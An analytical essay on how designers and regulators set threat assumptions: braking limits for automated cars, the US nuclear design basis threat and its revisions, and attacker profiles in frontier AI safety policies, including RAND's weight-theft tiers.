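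Deciding which percentile to use is easier with a rate per hour of driving. That is the approach of de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They call a situation reasonably foreseeable if a driver would meet it more often than some threshold, ε, and they set the limits so that

(cases per hour) × (exceedance probability per case) = ε

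The data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, for a total of 63 hours. The car in front slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. At that rate, it would brake harder than a limit set at the 95th percentile about once an hour, and harder than one set at the 99th percentile about every five hours. For the limit to be exceeded only once in 100 hours, the designer would have to set it at roughly the 99.95th percentile. Even then, a thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would encounter harder braking about 100 times a day.

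Most of these events would not end in a crash, because the automated car would also have to be at its minimum distance and respond as slowly and brake as weakly as the formula assumes. The right percentile depends on how likely an exceedance is to hurt someone, and how badly. It should be higher for pedestrians than for cars in front, because a collision at 44 km/h is much more likely to kill a pedestrian than someone with a seat belt and an airbag.

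A rate can mislead when it divides events by observations and each event spans many observations. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) examined 1,060,119 observations of US highway traffic and found 17 cases of hard braking that lasted two seconds, which it describes as occurring in fewer than 0.002% of observations. But the cameras recorded each car ten times a second, so one two-second event takes up about 20 observations. The share of driving time is closer to 0.03%, which is still small.

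Researchers use widely varying limits. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics* (2023) compares three versions of RSS whose limits for the front car's braking are 4.585, 7 and 8.086 m/s². The lowest and highest would give gaps of 61 m and 103 m in the example above. The same study derives limits of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks from the highD recordings. A designer could therefore cite real traffic data to support quite different following distances.

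### Extrapolating beyond the hardest braking on record

Rare events matter most for safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours, and argue that the public will expect automated cars to have one per billion. Showing this with driving data alone would take around 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again whenever they changed the software.

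Extreme-value theory tries to get more out of less data. It says that for most common distributions, the values above a high threshold u follow a particular family of curves, whatever the rest of the data look like. If a value is already above u, the chance that it exceeds u by more than z is approximately

(1 + γ × z / β)^(−1/γ)

The parameter β sets the scale and γ sets the shape. The curve ends at u − β/γ if γ is negative and has no upper limit otherwise.

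De Gelder and Op den Camp used this method on the hardest 10% of their braking events, about 130 in number, all above 1.18 m/s². They estimated β at 0.36 and γ at 0.051. They also tried kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observation and adds them all up. The two methods gave different limits for the same recordings:

| Exceedances allowed | Extreme-value fit | Kernel density estimate |
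|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | 2.34 m/s² | 3.01 m/s² |
| One in 100 hours | 3.36 m/s² | 5.41 m/s² |

The gap is wide in the second row because 63 hours of data contain little information about what happens once in 100 hours. Beyond the hardest braking on record, the kernel method's estimates depend on the shape of its bell curves, and de Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge choosing that shape for convenience. The curve used in extreme-value theory at least has a theoretical justification. Their rule of thumb is to have about 1/ε hours of data, or 100 hours for one exceedance in 100 hours.

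The fitted curve quickly becomes unreliable when extended further. It gives a limit of 8.9 m/s² for one exceedance in a million hours and 15 m/s² for one in a billion, and the second figure is more than tyres allow. The uncertainty is also very large. With 130 events, the standard error of γ is about 0.09. If γ is 0 instead of 0.051, the million-hour limit falls to 6.4 m/s², and if it is 0.1, the limit rises to 13 m/s². The true value could also be negative, so the data can't settle whether braking has an upper limit, although we know from physics that it does.

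For a front car's braking, the German assumption of 10 m/s² looks better than any extrapolation. It is close to a true physical limit, and in the example it requires 30 m more distance than a limit of 6 m/s², or less if the automated car has good brakes. But for a pedestrian who might step off the pavement, the physical limit is too high to plan for, so designers have to rely on estimates.

Extreme-value methods have done better at predicting how often crashes happen. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), researchers have used near misses in ordinary traffic to predict collision rates that agree with accident statistics, and this took much less driving than conventional statistical tests require. The method works when crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points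 out that some dangerous states never show up as near misses. For example, a driver might tailgate for an hour without a near miss because the car in front never brakes.

### Comparing the car with a careful driver

Regulators can also base limits on what a good driver could cope with. Under UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver would have avoided it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses models of human drivers to set this benchmark in three types of situation.

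De Gelder and Op den Camp built a simulated driver as a benchmark for automated cars. It reacts in 0.92 seconds on average and brakes at up to 6 m/s². When the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² and loses 85% of its speed, the simulated driver usually avoids a crash if both cars start at 20 m/s, but usually crashes if they start at 30 m/s. An automated car would therefore have to avoid the crash at 20 m/s, but regulators could excuse it for crashing at 30 m/s.

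This spares the designer from defending a particular percentile, but the result depends heavily on the simulated driver. That driver hit the braking car in front in about 1 of every 1,280 cases, which at 20.6 cases an hour is a collision every 62 hours. Real drivers go thousands of hours without one, so something is wrong with the model driver, the simulated situations or both. An automated car could match this benchmark and still be far more dangerous than an ordinary commuter. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that using it for real approval would require evidence that it is realistic.

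They also distinguish two ways of applying such a benchmark. A regulator can compare the average number of collisions across all situations, which allows a car to fail where a human would cope if it makes up for this elsewhere. Or the regulator can require the car to avoid every collision that a skilled driver would avoid. The second is closer to what most people would expect, but it could delay cars that are safer on average. Both can be too lenient towards a machine that reacts faster than people, because it may be able to prevent collisions that no human could.

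In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers have to demonstrate this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. A simulation needs assumptions about how other people drive, so manufacturers still have to choose limits on that behaviour when they build one.

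### What recordings of ordinary traffic leave out

Most recordings come from a few places in good conditions. The highD drones filmed six sites around Cologne between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., in sunny weather with little wind, so the data include no driving on ice or late at night. The median vehicle was in view for 14 seconds. Trucks made up 23% of the traffic, while a nearby counting station recorded 13% over the year, and Kruber and colleagues could only partly explain the difference. Since trucks brake more gently than cars, a braking limit that ignores vehicle type would be too low for ordinary traffic there.

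Limits also do not transfer well between types of road. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) fitted a standard model of driving to several sets of recordings. The level of braking that drivers seemed to find comfortable was lower on highways than in cities and suburbs. In Michigan, average braking was almost the same on highways and local roads, though the hardest-braking drivers braked harder on highways. The studies measure different things, so their results do not contradict each other, but a designer could not have predicted one from the other.

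*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, uses the past movements of nearby road users to estimate limits on their behavior, instead of using fixed values. This should help it adapt to rain or an aggressive local driving style. But gentle braking over the last few seconds is weak evidence for a low limit, because the same driver can still slam on the brakes when a child runs out.

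A harder problem is that automated cars change the traffic they drive in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator may accurately predict how people respond to one automated car, then fail when new software makes the car do something odd that confuses them. Recordings have the same weakness if they show people responding only to human drivers.

In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) used the UniD recordings from the street in Aachen to study remotely driven cars, many of which brake to a standstill if they lose their connection. The researchers simulated this from about 186,000 starting points and found high rates of rear-end collisions whenever the car braked substantially, because the driver behind sees no reason for it to stop. They stress that the simulation shows such crashes are plausible but does not estimate how often they would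 happen. Still, one remotely driven car with a bad connection could exceed the limit of 2.01 m/s² that Certad and colleagues found on the same street.

People may also change their own behavior as they learn how automated cars behave. Pedestrians who notice that these cars always stop might step out in front of them more often, and drivers might cut in more readily if they expect the car to yield. Manufacturers would have to watch for such changes themselves, because under the new global rules driving systems cannot rely on modifying themselves through learning on the road, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' note *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

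None of these data cover people who want to cause a crash. Suppose a fraudster learns that a certain model of car keeps 84 m behind the vehicle in front because it assumes that vehicle will brake at no more than 6 m/s². The fraudster can brake at 8 m/s² in front of it, wait for the impact and claim on the insurance. This almost never happened to automated cars in past traffic, partly because there were so few to target. A limit at the 99.95th percentile of ordinary braking gives no protection, because the fraudster deliberately brakes harder than the limit.

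## Using past attacks to set the threat nuclear plants must withstand

Security at nuclear power plants exists to stop people who mean harm, so operators can't disregard them the way car designers can mostly disregard the rare fraudster who brakes hard on purpose. Regulators therefore give operators a design basis threat, the official description of the adversary a facility must be able to withstand. It covers the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons, vehicles and tactics they might use. Any stronger adversary is a beyond-design-basis threat, which the state is mainly responsible for stopping.

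Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set the threat that commercial nuclear plants must withstand. It revised the threat twice in the first three decades, both times after attacks. In 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and someone drove a vehicle into a nuclear plant site, so the NRC added a vehicle bomb. In April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it assumed more attackers, more kinds of weapons and a bigger bomb. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a detailed public account of the second revision.

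The actual number of attackers and their weapons are secret. The public version mentions only several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from a knowledgeable insider. The design basis threat is the attack that the NRC judges plants must be ready for to protect the public adequately, and GAO stresses that terrorists could mount a larger one. A plant that prepares only for the design basis threat in effect treats it as the most that attackers can do.

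### The IAEA's five tasks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the main international body for nuclear safety and security, published *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* in 2021. This guidance, which does not bind member states, gives governments a step-by-step method. Intelligence services, police, regulators and others first pool what they know about possible adversaries in a national threat assessment. They consider at least 20 attributes, including money, group size, explosives, computer skills and willingness to die. Officials then turn this assessment into a design basis threat in five tasks.

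Officials first screen the adversaries. They identify the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences, and drop any adversary who could not cause them. They can also drop adversaries who have neither the motive nor the intention to attack, but the IAEA urges caution in doing so when the adversary is highly capable, because the evidence about motives may be too weak to rely on. Officials have to record why they dropped an adversary and reconsider if new information arrives.

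Next, officials sort the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and describe what each type can do. Third, they adjust these descriptions for policy. They usually raise the assumed abilities to allow for gaps in the intelligence or to keep the confidence of the public and of neighbouring countries, though they may lower them after weighing costs against benefits. They then tailor the threat to each site, for example by considering attacks by boat at a plant on a river but not at one in a desert. Finally, they consider comments from other agencies and affected parties, including operators, and one authority makes the decision and takes responsibility for it.

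Under this method, cost is not a factor until the third task. Anyone with access to the records can compare the threat before and after that task to see which attackers a plant is excused from stopping because it would cost too much.

The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months. It also suggests that countries consider designing new plants to withstand a stronger adversary than current intelligence supports, because improving a plant's defences after it opens can be expensive.

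### Three rules for describing the adversary

Officials may not exclude an adversary on the grounds that a plant's existing defences would stop it. Suppose a site has barriers that can stop any truck. If officials therefore leave truck bombs out of the threat, the operator no longer has to keep the barriers and may remove them to save money. The IAEA gives this reason for the rule, which it calls deliberately conservative.

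A second rule is that the attributes must form a credible combination. Combining the largest group from one attack, the biggest bomb from another and the best-placed insider from a third might produce an adversary unlike any real one. If each of these attributes appeared in 5% of attacks, independently of the others, all three would occur together in one attack in 8,000. Real attributes are not independent, though. Some dangerous combinations are more common than this because money buys both people and explosives. Others are less common because large groups are easier to detect and heavily loaded attackers move slowly. Officials have to judge which attributes go together, and there are rarely enough past cases to check their judgment.

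The third rule divides responsibility between the state and the operator. The state chooses a level of attacker ability above which it has the main responsibility for protection, and the design basis threat has to stay below that level. The operator may still help above it, for example by limiting the damage. This avoids asking a company to prepare for attackers no company could stop, but it protects the public only if the state plans for them. Lowering the threshold to save operators money increases the number of attackers the state has to deal with.

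### How NRC staff used attack records

The NRC's threat analysts began to develop a formal screening process in 1999 and used it for the 2003 revision of the design basis threat. They started with the capabilities that appeared in intelligence reports, such as types of weapons, and removed any that were already in the design basis threat or that a foreign army was more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining capability, they considered who had demonstrated it, where, how often and against what.

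According to GAO, the analysts considered whether the groups that had shown a capability operated in the United States or internationally, or only in other countries. They distinguished stable countries from those with a civil war or insurgency, reasoning that terrorists in the United States would find it harder to organise an attack and keep it secret. They checked whether a weapon was for sale on the open or black market. They also considered whether attackers had used the weapon against a target as well protected as a nuclear plant or an easier one, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in October 2002.

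The stability factor needs care because a group that has learned to use a weapon in a civil war has the skill to use it anywhere. In the United States, though, it may lack a way to bring the weapon in and train with it unnoticed. Analysts who discount the weapon for this reason are relying on police and border guards, so they should reconsider if policing gets worse or the weapon becomes easier to buy.

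To set the number of attackers, the analysts looked at past attacks worldwide and chose a figure within the range of most known terrorist cells. Some groups have been larger, such as the one that carried out the Moscow siege, which had about 40 people. The analysts considered a higher figure but decided that a larger cell would be more likely to attract attention before it could attack.

The NRC's analysts also had to decide what counted as one group. The 19 September 11 hijackers worked in four teams of four or five, and the analysts concluded that several such teams would not necessarily attack the same plant. That may be right, but it is an assumption about intent. The attacks had shown that one organisation could get 19 people into the country and keep their plan secret. Intelligence officials who spoke to GAO had no information contradicting the NRC's figure, but they stressed that the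 size of a future attack was very uncertain and that little was known about threats to nuclear plants. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider attacks by multiple coordinated teams with many members.

Records of vehicle bombs were better. The largest in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT (about 2.2 tonnes), and the 1996 bomb at a US military residence in Saudi Arabia was among the largest anywhere. The bomb size the NRC eventually chose was larger than most terrorist vehicle bombs, officials told GAO, but some attackers could exceed it.

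For other elements of the threat, the analysts relied more on judgment. They limited the weight each attacker could carry, because attackers might prefer speed to extra equipment. For a bomb on a boat, they picked a size that could seriously damage a plant's water intake. They reasoned that a larger bomb would add little, which makes this a good way to set a bound. They left out attackers who arrive by air, because terrorists had rarely used that tactic against a fixed site.

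### What industry and the commissioners changed

In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to plant owners, other federal agencies and state governments. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), objected to three parts of it. The staff then revised the draft, and the NRC's commissioners settled the final version by majority vote in April. GAO followed the main elements through this process:

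| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | Within the range of most known cells | Accepted it |
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely, easy to detect, and some sites lack space for barriers | The smaller size that industry had suggested | Accepted it |
| Weapons | Too costly to defend against, and typical of a foreign enemy | Fewer weapons than in the draft | Removed two more |
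| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept despite the objection | Kept, but let plants reduce the likelihood by vetting staff |
| Weight per attacker | None reported | A limit based on speed of movement | Lowered the limit |

The objection about space for barriers concerns the plants, not what terrorists can build. The distance at which a blast weakens to a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so a bomb twice as large requires barriers about 26% farther away. Some sites did not own enough land for that. The staff agreed to the smaller bomb, partly because terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft assumed and partly because the larger size would not be reasonable or practical.

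One commissioner wanted to keep the larger bomb as the standard and exempt sites without enough land. This seems better than setting a smaller bomb for everyone, which did not require plants with plenty of land to use that land. Sites with enough land would have had to prepare for the larger bomb, and the NRC would have had a list of the sites that could not.

NEI estimated that defending against one of the proposed weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. For the country's 65 sites, that comes to $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. Another weapon would have made the bullet-resistant shielding at plants obsolete. The staff dropped several weapons because terrorists had rarely used them, even where they were easy to get. But the staff kept one NEI had objected to, because terrorists had used it worldwide since the 1970s.

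The commissioners removed that weapon and one other, even though the intelligence behind both was fairly strong. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, although nobody had used it in an attack there. The other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner voted to keep both and told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable.

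Defending against a violent insider was the most expensive item. NEI put the cost at $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million per site each year for extra staff, or $325 million a year for staff across the country. By the industry's count, all the security improvements since September 2001 had cost just over $1.2 billion, and the extra staff would have cost more than that within four years. These are the industry's own estimates, and it had a reason to overstate the costs.

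The commissioners kept the insider in the threat but added that a plant could make an insider less likely through a human reliability programme. The programme had to include background checks, drug and alcohol testing, psychological evaluations and a yearly review by the worker's supervisor. This may well reduce the chance that a dangerous person gets or keeps a job at the plant, but it does not reduce what that person could do once inside.

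### Enemies of the United States

NEI also argued that the disputed weapons and the larger bomb were typical of an "enemy of the United States". A 1967 rule exempts plants from defending against such enemies, whether foreign governments or other persons. According to NRC officials, the rule was written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.

The commissioners did not use this rule to exempt plants from defending against al Qaeda. They did consider whether any of the staff's proposals described an enemy of this kind, and one commissioner put the two weapons in that category. The rule originally excluded certain attackers because of who they were, but here it served as a reason to exclude weapons that terrorists could buy. The commissioners asked the NRC's lawyers to explain how to tell when an attack is the work of such an enemy. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but not a paper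 for the commissioners to approve.

Private guards have limits, and the commissioners cited airborne attack as a threat that the federal government has to handle. Guards have to keep attackers from destroying the equipment that prevents a release of radioactive material. The commissioners said guards do not have to defeat the attackers, because that might require offensive tactics that the law bars private forces from using.

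### Two readings of the changes

GAO called the NRC's process generally logical and well defined, but found that it gave the appearance that industry's views on what was feasible had shaped the threat assessment. GAO did not accuse industry of dictating the result. To save time after September 11, the NRC had the same analysts study the intelligence and collect industry's comments during the same few months.

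NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence, several rounds of internal review, and consideration of whether the necessary defences were reasonable. The last reason partly supports the criticism, because the cost of a defence is not evidence about terrorists. The staff also settled on exactly the bomb size NEI had suggested, which is suspicious. But they kept a weapon that industry wanted to remove, as well as the violent insider, which was the most expensive of the features industry objected to. Industry pressure alone does not explain those choices. A plausible explanation is that the staff gave way only where the records were thin.

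GAO also criticized the commissioners for not saying how they decided what is reasonable for a private guard force, though it accepted that they could consider this. For instance, they had not said whether they considered cost or how much help they expected from the police. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and that the voting records already explained the decisions.

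Discretion has some value, because nobody can list every future weapon in advance. But the document that summarised the commissioners' changes gave no reason for removing the two weapons, and the individual explanations have different consequences. If a weapon was removed because using it marks the attacker as a foreign enemy, the government has to prepare for it, but if it was removed because the defence is too expensive, that decision could change once someone sells a cheaper shield.

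It is reasonable to consider cost when planning a plant's defences. A designer has to do so to minimise the total cost of defence and breaches, and the IAEA expects operators to report what defending against a proposed threat would cost them. But cost causes problems when it influences the threat assessment itself. If analysts write that terrorists are unlikely to use a weapon when their real objection is the price of stopping it, the government may not realise that it has to prepare for that weapon. GAO recommended that a different office handle industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed, although its officials said they would separate the initial analysis from contact with industry in future.

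### A stricter threat for similar sites

The US Energy Department writes its own design basis threat for its sites, including some where saboteurs could release radioactive material much as they could at a power plant. The department and the NRC used similar intelligence to choose the number of attackers and analyzed past vehicle bombs in similar ways, but the department's threat includes weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's does not. NRC staff had considered some of those weapons but removed them during drafting. Including them would have forced power plants to take substantial further measures.

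The two agencies had much the same evidence but set different limits on the threat. Differences in the likely harm do not seem to explain this, because the sites being compared have a similar danger of sabotage. Who pays may matter more. When the NRC leaves a weapon out, it spares private companies the cost of defending against it and leaves the problem to the government. The Energy Department cannot shift the problem to the government in this way because it is already part of it.

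The Energy Department requires sites that store nuclear weapons, or the material to make them, to withstand an even greater threat. Its officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a nuclear weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage. NRC officials added that thieves need more ability than saboteurs because they have to get out, while saboteurs willing to die only have to get in.

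The first argument is a good reason to set a stricter threat, because more severe consequences justify spending more on defence. The second is less convincing, because if theft is harder than sabotage, weaker groups will fail at it anyway, and guards at a power plant face more groups that could succeed.

### The rule proposed in 2026

On 26 June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a major revision of its security rules. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* quotes NRC Chairman Ho Nieh as saying that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". For power reactors, however, the proposal keeps the design basis threat as the reference and changes what plants must do about it.

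Plants now have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Plants that chose the new objective would instead have to prevent any release of radioactive material that exceeds certain dose limits, which the NRC already uses in licensing. They would look for "achievable target sets". A target set is a combination of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause a release. It is achievable if the attackers in the design basis threat could disable it, staff could not fix the situation in time, and the release would then inevitably exceed the limits.

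A plant would be exempt from most of the physical protection rules for reactors if it found no achievable target set, even without counting on guards, alarms or emergency action by its staff. If it found none only by counting on some of those measures, it could limit its security programme to making sure they work. A plant with achievable target sets would have to follow the rules in full. The NRC expects the new alternatives to suit mostly new types of reactor with security built into the design.

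This would make the design basis threat more important. If it is set too low, a plant may have too few guards under the current rules, but under the proposal a new plant might have none at all, because its engineers had shown that the assumed attackers could not cause a large release. If the real attackers brought one of the weapons that the commissioners removed in 2003, the analysis might no longer hold, and nobody on site would be able to fight them. Engineers could reduce this danger by testing their designs against a stronger adversary than the official one.

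Plants that still needed a response force would no longer have to keep at least ten armed responders on site. They could choose their own number, and could rely partly on the police, or entirely if the NRC approved in advance. They would run fewer drills. "Reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance", which the commissioners decided in 2016 meant the same thing in practice. Some separate storage sites for spent fuel would no longer have to protect against the design basis threat, because fuel in dry casks is less dangerous than an operating reactor. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with almost all of it going to industry.

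The proposal would also loosen parts of the vetting that the commissioners relied on in 2003 when they softened the assumption about insiders. Workers whose supervisors see them often would no longer need a yearly review, repeat credit checks would end, and plants would test most employees for drugs less often. The NRC argues that supervisors who see their staff regularly will notice problems, and that repeat credit checks have added little. The IAEA warns against counting existing defences when judging an adversary, because operators may later remove them. Although each change looks small, the NRC should at least check whether insider threats are still as unlikely as it assumed.

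In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that under the proposed changes guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, adds that local police have other priorities, lack the training and resources to fight terrorists, and might arrive late. But the group welcomes stricter protection against the theft of certain reactor fuels that terrorists could use in a nuclear weapon.

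The NRC says that existing plants would meet the new objective if they kept preventing core damage, but this does not really answer the criticism, because those plants could also choose the new alternatives. How much protection they would lose depends on how many chose them and how strictly the NRC checked their analyses. The objection about the police is strongest for plants where attackers could cause a release within minutes, and weaker for a reactor that would stay safe for days without staff action.

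The Union of Concerned Scientists also reports that the NRC recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, where the threat analysts worked in 2003. The proposed new rule depends heavily on the design basis threat, so both its critics and its supporters need good threat analysis.

The rule is not yet final. Public comments closed on 27 July 2026. In February the agency planned to publish the final version on 23 November (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026), but by September the date had moved to 12 January 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). In late October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026), but that change dealt with evidence for reactor licences.

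Protection against beyond-design-basis threats may also shrink. An existing rule requires companies that design new reactors to assess how the building and cooling systems would cope if a large airliner hit, though they do not have to stop the airliner. According to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), the rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it.

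### An attack that has never happened

Nobody has caused a large release of radioactive material by attacking an American nuclear plant in the nearly 50 years since the first design basis threat, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, 50 independent years without such an attack are compatible with a rate of up to 3/50, or 6% a year, about one attack every 17 years. The years are also not really comparable, because the attackers, the weapons and the plants' defences all changed during that time.

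A record with no attacks also gives regulators no information about how strong an attacker would be. They have to estimate that from attacks on other targets, and Energy Department officials told GAO that it is hard to find any equivalent to a ground assault on a nuclear site. Those attacks do establish a minimum for what attackers can do. The Oklahoma City bombing, for example, showed that a few people without state backing could build a bomb of more than two tonnes.

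Past attacks are less useful for estimating the typical attacker at a nuclear plant. Terrorists choose the size of their group to suit the target, and most past targets had little protection. A group that wanted to storm a plant with armed guards would probably recruit more people or look for an insider. The size range of most known cells may therefore reflect how many attackers were enough for embassies and theatres.

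Records of past attacks cannot show the most that future attackers could do. Lyman (2026) recalls in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that before September 2001, security analysts worried mainly about vehicle bombs and ground assaults by heavily armed groups. Terrorists had not yet flown hijacked airliners into buildings, so screening weapons by how often terrorists had used them would have excluded airliners even on September 10. The IAEA advises officials to consider credible abilities that no adversary has yet shown, and it mentions drone attacks. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because officials have no past cases to count and must decide for themselves what is credible. Lyman notes that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by jets or drones.

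The absence of an attack may not even mean that nobody was able to carry one out. Al Qaeda considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target for September 11. According to the official 9/11 Commission, whose findings Lyman recounts, the plotters decided against it partly because they thought the airspace around the plant was protected. They were wrong about that. A record of attacks would show only that the plant was not attacked that year, although the plotters had the pilots and the plan to hit it.

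## Attacker profiles in AI policies, and the incidents that test them

A nuclear plant gets its description of the attacker from a regulator, but AI developers mostly write their own in frontier safety policies, their published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. California requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is still unclear what counts as one. If a policy covers "well-resourced" attackers without specifying their resources, a violation will be hard to prove.

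### RAND's five tiers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale from RAND (2024), which developed it for a report on protecting model weights from theft. The scale has five attacker tiers, OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which compare an attack to what a certain group of people could do:

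| Tier | People | Time | Budget up to | Equipment and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None in advance | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled staff |
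| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The steps between tiers are large and uneven. If "several months" means four, an OC3 operation takes about 40 person-months and an OC4 operation takes 1,200. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

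RAND consulted experts to develop the tiers and interviewed 32 people for the report: 12 security specialists from government and industry, 14 senior staff at AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The tiers are therefore expert judgments about where to divide a continuum rather than measurements of attackers.

The researchers then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts rated how feasible each was for each tier, on a scale from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND's five security levels follow from these ratings. Level 3, for example, is the protection a developer needs against OC3. A defensive measure generally belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1. Eight attacks scored 1 for the first three tiers but higher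 for OC4 or OC5, so a developer who does not plan for OC4 or OC5 can leave out the defences against those eight.

If an expert called an attack infeasible for a tier whose members had already carried it out several times, RAND disregarded that opinion. It could not correct overestimates of attackers' abilities in the same way, because an attack that nobody has seen may still be feasible. The experts also agreed less about the two strongest tiers, OC4 and OC5, than about the lower ones, so the ratings for those two are the least certain.

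Each rating describes a single operation. If 20 groups attack and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. A developer who takes a low rating to mean that a successful attack is unlikely is assuming that few groups will try.

Putting every attacker on one scale also hides differences between them. Insiders share OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures needed only partly overlap. A developer could spend that much on network security and still be open to theft by a senior researcher. Money is an especially poor measure of what states can do. It might cost $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over someone's browser, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less.

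### Which attackers the policies name

Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by 21 April 2026. He copied every description of an attacker from their passages on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Eight of them describe attackers as follows:

| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone moderately skilled, for example at undergraduate level |
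| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; expert-backed teams with moderate resources | No description |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A malicious expert or non-expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
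| Meta | From small cells with little skill to a group with extensive resources | No person, but work that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | From low-skilled people to experts with PhDs | From low-skilled people to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, xAI defined unacceptable misuse by the damage, such as more than 100 deaths, and not by who might cause it. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not described attackers in public. They arguably have the most need to, because they cannot withdraw a model or monitor its users once people have downloaded the weights.

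Many of the labels are too vague to test against. Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled actor is someone with a STEM education, who could be a pharmacist or a web designer. Zhang asks what makes someone an expert and how much money "well-resourced" means. Two testers could answer these questions differently, recruit different people, and both correctly report that they followed the policy.

### Who four of the policies leave out

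Anthropic's policy dates from July 2026. The policy versions from Google DeepMind (September 2025), OpenAI (April 2025) and Magic (July 2024) were current when Zhang did his survey. All four policies cover someone with modest training who wants a biological weapon, but they differ on stronger attackers.

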